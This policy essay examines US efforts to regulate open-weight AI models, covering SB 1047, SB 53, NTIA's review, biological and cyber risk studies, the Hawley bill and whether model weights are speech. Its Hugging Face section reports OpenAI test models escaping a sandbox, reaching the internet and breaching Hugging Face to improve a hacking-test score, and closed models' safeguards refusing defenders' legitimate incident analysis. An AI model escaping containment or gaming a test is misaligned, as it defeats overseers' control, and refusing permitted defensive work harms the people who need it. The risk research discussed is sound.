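Three of the largest sellers of closed models tried to stop SB 1047, and a fourth asked for a weaker bill and then gave it lukewarm support. This is strong evidence against the claim that incumbents wrote the bill. Early versions also contained a clause that an incumbent would be unlikely to draft, which required developers to publish uniform prices for access to covered models and barred them from anti-competitive conduct in setting prices. Wiener dropped the pricing requirement in August after complaints from start-ups and larger companies.

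Critics could still argue that the bill would help incumbents, regardless of who wrote it. In Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, a partner at the firm called it "blatant regulatory capture" because large companies had the lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions. House Science Committee Democrats worried that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulator. That prediction about what would happen after the bill passed could be right, but it doesn't explain why the firms opposed the bill.

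### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

Another accusation of self-interest concerned the sponsor. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and launched publicly in July 2024. Critics, including the news site Pirate Wires, pointed out that the bill would require developers to hire outside auditors, which could bring Gray Swan business. One signatory of the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* claimed that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but did not name anyone.

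Hendrycks responded that month by announcing he would give up his shares in Gray Swan, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their AI investments. He also advised Musk's xAI, for a one-dollar salary and no shares.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest for a time, and he should have dealt with it before critics raised it. But there is little sign that the bill was designed for Gray Swan. The April text made outside certification optional. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed compulsory audits that would not start until 2028. The sponsor may have asked for them, though no public record shows that it did. The market for these audits would also have been small, because so few developers were above the threshold.

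### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main reason was that the bill based its rules on a model's size and cost instead of the risk from how people used it. A small model used in a sensitive setting would be exempt, while a large one doing harmless work would face strict rules. He also feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

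Newsom's reasoning resembled Howard's, but it could have led to a law that open developers liked even less. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover small models too, and most of the models people download are small. Newsom did not give harm to open models as a reason in his veto message.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener drew on its report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but mainly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

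SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. This makes little difference, because the law imposes no shutdown duty and doesn't ban risky releases, and the publisher of an open model can write a report as easily as anyone else. The maximum penalty is $1 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

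New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment again included letting others copy and modify the model. The AI Alliance, an industry group launched by IBM and Meta, warned that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open models in New York. As with SB 1047, the warning fairly described what might happen to a model whose safeguards users could remove, but it did not apply to every open release.

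New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases, so the law, like SB 53, mainly requires disclosure from open developers. It takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed it and also called for a federal law.

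## The US government's 2024 review and the evidence on risk

In July 2024, while California's legislature was still amending SB 1047, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the federal government's review of whether to restrict open models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to study the question. The Center for AI Safety had sent its proposed thresholds to NTIA a year before the review was published. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government watch for danger and leave open models unrestricted for the time being.

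### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and consider restrictions if a model crossed one. Officials would also test closed models, because open ones usually acquire the same abilities some months later. NTIA called that interval, when restrictions work best, the "policymaking runway".

An appendix uses a grid to show how this might work for the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person still needs when using the model, and how hard the materials are to buy. If a person with a specialised master's degree could succeed with materials that any supplier may legally sell, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already tightly controlled the materials that person needed, the government would do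 nothing. But if an average adult could succeed even with tightly controlled materials, it would consider restricting the models, both open and closed. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, but it shows that the agency was willing to consider restricting open models.

NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. The government did not yet have the staff or knowledge to monitor these risks, and evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had released a model that posed it. Lawmakers may also have too little time to respond. SB 1047 took more than six months to go from introduction to a final vote, about as long as open models now take to catch up with closed ones.

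The Trump administration was friendlier to open models than NTIA had been. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, said that the government should create a supportive environment for open models and that the decision to release one was up to its developer. It argued that American open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards. Some monitoring continued under the plan, which directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute, to evaluate leading American and foreign models.

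### Marginal risk as a procedure

NTIA counted a risk against open models only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open models already in circulation. The last comparison matters because banning a new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of computers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which all had an interest in open models. The paper's worked examples include using AI to search software for flaws that a hacker could exploit.

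| Step | Finding in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, could find flaws faster |
| 2. Measure the risk without open models | Already serious, since an attacker needs only one flaw and free tools for finding flaws are common |
| 3. List existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, protect systems in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws |
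| 4. Look for marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model; closed providers might not recognise misuse either, because defenders make the same requests |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the models too and know their own systems better |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and stronger models do not upset the balance |

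Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models had already harmed victims, anyone could adapt them to depict a particular person, and many ran on a laptop. Because the models could not feasibly be recalled, they recommended acting against the adapted versions and the sites that spread the images.

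They also checked seven published studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and judged six incomplete. This meant that the six had not shown that open models added to the danger, not that they were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues note that the procedure does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive models made an attack 10% easier than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the tenth would leave the attack about 2.6 times as easy as at the start. A regulator therefore has to look at the absolute danger as well as the increase from each release.

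### The early studies of biological risk

Two exercises in 2023 did much to persuade policymakers that language models could help terrorists make biological weapons. In the first, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. In the second, which involved some of the same researchers, participants asked two versions of Llama 2 malicious questions about a historical pandemic virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but the one without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the information they wanted.

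Neither exercise had a control group of people who used only a search engine. This was the main criticism in 1a3orn's November 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science?*, which checked every biological citation in a policy paper that argued against releasing powerful open models. Most of the citations led back to the MIT exercise. The best of the others were Anthropic's statements about tests whose data outsiders could not see. 1a3orn concluded that the long list of references gave only an illusion of evidence, and complained that a single foundation had funded most of the weak papers.

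Two studies with control groups followed in early 2024. At RAND, small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave biological tasks to 50 experts and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, 1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023, and NTIA agreed the next year that no current model offered more help than the internet.

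That conclusion did not last long, as the companies' own assessments changed in 2025 (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological questions, reports that Anthropic treats Claude Opus 4.8 in much the same way, and describes the evidence as showing that such help is plausible. These precautions did not demonstrate harm, and they still depended largely on tests that the companies ran themselves.

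### The case for restriction: help for attackers

The case for restricting open weights combines four claims: some models would give attackers serious help, safeguards on open weights fail, nobody can undo a release, and defenders adapt too slowly. The usual objection to the first claim is that dangerous information is already public and that the laboratory work is the hard part of making a weapon.

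OpenAI put the claim to an unusually demanding test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what a capable attacker could turn the model into, as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and played that part using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the model to refuse almost no requests, without damaging its general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

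The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its term for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking version improved little. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

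OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model did not reach High capability even after this training. OpenAI was judging its own product, and its researchers conceded that better data or tools might have made the model more capable. When they compared it with rival open models, they did not give the rivals the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of small steps could take open models to a dangerous level, and that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued.

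Open models may since have reached it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, had roughly the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out five months after OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. But CAISI did not publish a test of GLM-5.2's knowledge of dangerous biology. Its biology questions measured only how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Overall ability is an imperfect guide to a particular skill, so the public evidence does not show how capable the leading open models are in dangerous biology.

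The evidence on hacking is better. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, in July 2026. In one test the model had to break into a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

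| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Full control gained in browser-engine tasks, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it a way in. This ability goes well beyond what Kapoor and colleagues found in early 2024, but the tests do not show that anyone has used the model to commit crimes. Closed models were still far more dangerous when used by skilled people, but their providers can watch for misuse.

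### Whether safeguards hold

People generally accept that refusals don't protect an open model from a determined user. GLM-5.2's refusals had gaps even without tampering. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated bad purpose.

Supporters of openness object that users sometimes defeat the safeguards on closed models too, so the fair comparison is with a closed model as it works in practice. They also argue that a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, so an attacker has nothing to unlock.

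The main evidence on leaving hazardous knowledge out of training data comes from O'Brien and colleagues, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several small models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter used only a list of keywords and removed 8 to 9% of documents. A less strict filter sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

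The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects but had little of the targeted knowledge. The researchers then tried to add that knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this training, whereas a few hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier defences.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information anyway, so the model might add little. The models were small, and the test questions were harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and a serious attacker could use far more computing power, though the researchers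 thought good training material would be harder to get.

Partial filtering may not help. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological ability. Filtering is also less promising for hacking, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that the skills that make leading models valuable seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous.

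### Irreversible release and the speed of defence

Both sides rightly accept that nobody can undo a release, but they dispute how much this matters. People stop using old models as better ones appear. The largest models also need commercial data centres, which NTIA notes makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective against them than against small models. Irreversibility also protects laboratories and hospitals that rely on an open model. And it does no harm if the model is harmless, so this claim matters only if the claim about serious help is also true.

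Whether defenders can keep up depends largely on how long open models take to match a closed model's new ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that this interval had shrunk. CAISI had estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The table compares these estimates with later ones from Epoch AI and Raschka.

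| Source and date | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | Leading models of the time | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
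| Epoch AI, later in 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable. They suggest that open models are catching up in general ability, but the trend in hacking is less clear after the summer. The Decoder reports that AISI warned the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

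The objection is that defenders can use the same models, and can start with the closed ones before attackers have an open equivalent. A software company can search its own code for flaws and fix them. This works much better for Google than for a hospital with old equipment and two technicians. It works worse still in biology, where a model may speed up the design of a vaccine but people must still test, make and distribute it. However, companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen their orders whether or not models are restricted, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, recommends stronger screening alongside safeguards in the models.

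### The case for openness

Supporters say open models benefit scrutiny, research, defence, competition and privacy. The evidence for these benefits is real but consists mostly of examples, and hardly anyone has measured them in a way that allows direct comparison with the risks.

CAISI's own work shows how open weights help outside scrutiny. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, so it did not have to use Z.ai's service. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run. The objection is that weights reveal little about the training data, and that governments can examine closed models by agreement. CAISI did this with American models, whose developers let it switch off some safeguards.

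Kapoor and colleagues argue that scientists need models they can take apart and that do not change or disappear. Closed providers regularly retire models, and their safety filters can block legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how removing data changes a model. Critics reply that vetted researchers could get access without a public release. *ABC-Bench* suggests that developers could leave the most dangerous biological skills out of widely available models and offer some of those skills to accredited scientists. Vetting would suit an established laboratory better than a student or a researcher in a country whose institutions the developer does not know.

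Open models let small companies build products without paying a closed provider, which increases product competition. They do less for competition in training models, because training is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more. Openness also does not reduce Nvidia's dominance in chips.

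Running a model on one's own machines gives the user privacy, but no technical measure can give hospitals that privacy without also giving it to criminals.

Defence is the most disputed of the five benefits. The argument that attackers and defenders share the same tools was fairly abstract until July 2026, when a company had to use an open model to defend itself against a real attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

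On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered any public model, and did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

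The following week OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them in a closed environment without internet access. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, the models escaped, reached the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the models were looking for information that would improve their score on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI said the attack had not compromised customer data.

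To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also meant they did not have to send any of the stolen credentials outside the company.

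Advocates of restriction could fairly treat the attack as a warning. It showed that AI models can carry out a serious intrusion without human direction, and open models may be able to do the same within months. OpenAI was able to pause its tests once it knew what was happening, but if a criminal had been running an equally capable open model on private hardware, nobody else could have switched it off.

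Supporters of openness drew the opposite lesson, and within days many AI companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to ban open models. The attacking models were closed, so a law on releasing weights would not have prevented the attack. Keeping the weights secret had not ensured that their owner controlled the models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called this overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports his reply that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

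The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It also undermines an assumption behind the reassuring 2024 result, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. But Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Providers could give security teams special access, though a small company might not have arranged it before an attack and would still have to send its secrets to an outsider.

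Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack records and would not refuse, but it did not need one with the most advanced hacking skills. A rule limited to models with exceptional abilities might have left GLM-5.2 available, while a ban on Chinese models would have taken it away from an American company during an attack.

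## Senator Hawley's bill to punish trade in Chinese AI

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on Chinese models about eighteen months before the attack on Hugging Face. He introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's draft, this bill reached the Senate, and on one reading it could have sent people to prison for downloading an open model.

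Hawley had co-written the 2023 licensing framework, but his new bill had no safety test or compute threshold. Its restrictions depended only on whether technology came from China or went there. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, his office called DeepSeek's model "data-harvesting" and said the bill's purpose was economic superiority over China.

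### What the bill would forbid

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers "technology or intellectual property that could be used to contribute to artificial intelligence" capabilities. Technology includes software, chips, hard drives and a "tenor processing unit", presumably a misspelling of Google's tensor processing unit. Artificial intelligence includes any "software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, collect data or interact with people. Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, researchers at Berkeley, pointed out in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that this definition describes all software.

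| Ban | What it covers | Required intent | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China | Wilful for a crime; none stated for a civil penalty | 20 years in prison and $1 million; civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction |
| Export | The same kinds of technology, sent to China or transferred within it | As for imports | As for imports |
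| Joint research | AI research in China, or with or for a Chinese company, university or agency | Intentional | $1 million for a person, $100 million for an organisation; loss of federal contracts and grants |
| Investment | Stakes in, or loans to, Chinese AI developers tied to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses | Knowing; wilful for a crime | 20 years in prison and $1 million |

Press reports correctly gave the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, although the 20-year figure does not appear in the bill itself. For imports and exports, the bill takes its penalties from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code, these are a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison for an individual, or both. Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) gives the civil penalty as the larger of the two amounts in the table. The investment ban uses the penalties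 of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has the same criminal maximum.

The research ban carried no prison term, but it would have made the offence an "aggravated felony" under immigration law. A permanent resident convicted of writing a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university could have been deported. According to Gupta and Reddie, 19% of American AI publications had a Chinese co-author.

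Gupta and Reddie also asked how an American company could avoid importing any Chinese work. PyTorch and NumPy, free software that most AI development relies on, contain code by engineers at Chinese institutions, and closed models such as ChatGPT almost certainly depend on this software.

The export ban could have harmed open models even more than the import ban would have. Hawley's bill borrowed the export law's penalties but not its exception for published information. That exception had kept open weights out of the Biden administration's rule. Gupta and Reddie argued that if an American researcher posted code and a Chinese university downloaded it, the researcher would have exported it. By the same reasoning, Meta could not have published another Llama model without exporting it to China. Blocking Chinese internet addresses would not have helped for long, since anyone elsewhere could pass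 on a copy. Without the exception, the export ban would have been a de facto ban on American open models. The bill told the Commerce Department to write regulations within 90 days, and the department might have restored the exception, but the bill did not require it to.

### Would a student in Ohio commit an offence?

Suppose the bill had become law and, after its 180-day delay, a student in Ohio downloaded R1's weights from Hugging Face.

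On the broad reading, downloading DeepSeek's weights is an import, because the weights are software or something very like it, DeepSeek developed them in China, and the download brings a copy into the United States. 404 Media read the bill this way in *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* and concluded that anyone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face 20 years in prison. The law firm McGuireWoods went further in *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, describing the bill as prohibiting Americans' use of Chinese AI.

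The bill never defines "importation", so the narrow reading gives the word its normal meaning of bringing something across a border. If Hugging Face already had a copy on an American server, the student's download crossed no border, and the importer was whoever had put the file there. The import ban also does not mention possession or use, so a student who had downloaded R1 before it took effect could have kept running it. McGuireWoods' summary was too broad on that point. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

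The broad reading is stronger for a download from a server in China. The bill covers intellectual property as well as objects, so its drafters evidently meant it to reach more than physical shipments. The narrow reading seems better for a download from an American server, though few students know where a website's files are stored.

A prison sentence would have required a person to act "willfully", which in this kind of law generally means knowing that the conduct is illegal. A student who deliberately downloaded a model but had never heard of the ban would not have committed a crime on either reading, though one who announced online that they were defying it could have been convicted on the broad reading. The civil penalty has no stated requirement of intent, so on the broad reading even the student who was unaware of the ban could have owed up to $300,000.

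The research ban might have applied to the student too. It forbids intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly from a Chinese company. DeepSeek's paper on how it trained R1 is plainly such information, so downloading it from the company's website could have led to a fine of up to $1 million.

### Who wanted the bill

Hawley's public complaint was about companies. According to the Latin Times, he asked on X the day he introduced the bill why the United States was letting "American tech giants like Microsoft" help China develop AI. Microsoft had a well-known research laboratory in Beijing, and it added R1 to its cloud service that same day. His office's summary of the research and investment bans mentioned only companies, though the bill's text also covered individuals.

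Hawley's bill had no co-sponsors. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, lists no action after the bill was introduced. The bill was still with the Judiciary Committee in July 2026, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

No safety group or AI company is publicly known to have asked for the bill. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI models' outputs, and sellers of closed models would have gained from losing a cheap rival. But the bill would also have closed Microsoft's Beijing laboratory by prohibiting Americans from doing AI research in China, and it would have made the free software that every laboratory uses legally risky. A company seeking protection from DeepSeek could have asked for the import ban alone.

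Civil liberties groups, academics and people with ties to open AI models opposed the bill. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told 404 Media that it was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI. TechInformed quoted Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow and former head of public policy at Stability AI, calling it "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI" so far. Gupta, who also advised the FBI on AI, and Reddie accepted that worries about China's military use of AI were legitimate, but doubted that the government had the staff to enforce the bill and predicted that it would not pass without heavy changes.

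### Bans on government use

Measures limited to government have been much more successful. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices two days after Hawley introduced his bill, and New York and Virginia followed in February 2025. These orders cover public employees' work phones but leave employees free to use DeepSeek at home. They are also easier to justify for the app than for the weights, because only the app sends what users type to servers in China.

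Congress restricted more than the app in the defence act for 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces a clause that gave the Defense Department 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the investment firm High Flyer, including downloaded weights. Defence contractors may not use such AI to perform their contracts, but the clause does not stop them from using it for other customers. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers, for example for research or testing.

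For companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer, the clause only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises it as also prohibiting systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. A separate section bars DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

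The No Adversarial AI Act would cover the whole executive branch. Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in June 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would have a federal council list AI developed by foreign adversaries and update the list at least every 180 days, and the director of the White House budget office would publish it. A company would count as a foreign adversary entity if, for example, someone based in an adversary country owns at least 20% of it. Agencies would only have to "review and consider" removing the listed systems, although SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reported that the bill would block them. Agencies could also make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical work.

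The bill imposes no duty or penalty on the public, so the Ohio student could download anything on the list. A public list might still deter private companies from using the models it named. The Act's provisions also appeared in an amendment drafted for the House floor in August 2025 (House Rules Committee (2025)), but the House bill was still in committee in June 2026.

### Whether weights are speech

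A government can usually choose which software it uses, but punishing a private person for publishing or downloading a model raises a First Amendment question that no American court has settled.

The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley in the 1990s, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the government's permission before publishing it, so he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas to one another much as mathematicians use equations. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the full court never ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts have often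 cited it.

The Ohio student has a better precedent in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code for much the same reason. The short program that runs R1 would probably count as speech there. Neither case decided whether a file of weights counts as speech.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the First Amendment generally does not protect the distribution of model weights (Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). A programmer can read source code, but even an expert cannot learn what a model's developer meant by reading billions of numbers. He compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on object code. He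 also rejects the argument that weights are speech because they convey information about the model. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had answered a similar argument about code by observing that a padlock is the best possible explanation of how it works, yet nobody thinks selling padlocks is speech.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) agree that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Scher works at MIRI, and both support restrictions on release. They add that even if courts did protect weights, a system of approval before release could survive with proper procedural safeguards, but Hawley's bill set out no such procedure.

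Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive for someone who downloads a model to run a chatbot, but weaker for a scientist who studies the weights to find out how the model reasons. He accepts that scientific data may be protected, but says people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. He also concedes that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game on the grounds that its object code is not speech. He thought this mattered little in practice because most people use models through the cloud. That reasoning is less convincing for a ban on everything China develops, which might cover DeepSeek's cloud service as well as its weights.

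Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. Dean Ball, a policy writer who wants courts to protect AI as expression, warned in mid-2026 that advocates must get beyond the slogan "code is speech" and find better test cases (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

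### The right to receive and the TikTok ruling

DeepSeek could not bring the case, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Hugging Face or the student could, and the student could rely on the right to receive information. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that this right protects AI outputs whatever their source. The closest precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that addressees return a card before the Post Office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The mail included the *Peking Review*, a Chinese state magazine. If the government cannot require Americans to return a card to receive Chinese propaganda, it is hard to see how it could imprison them for downloading a chatbot that repeats it, unless the chatbot poses some danger that a magazine doesn't.

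In response, the government would cite the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), issued twelve days before Hawley introduced his bill. The Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government's interest was in preventing China from collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users.

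That reasoning applies poorly to open weights, because a model running on the student's laptop sends no data to China. The government could instead point to hidden flaws in the model, which are a real security concern, but an import ban that also covers weather software and hard drives would be hard to defend as no broader than necessary. If the government relied on the danger of propaganda, it would be objecting to content, and a court would probably apply a much stricter test. The TikTok law also let the company avoid the ban through a sale, imposed only civil penalties and did not punish users. However, the Court was notably deferential about China and stressed that its ruling was narrow, so neither side can be sure how far the ruling extends.

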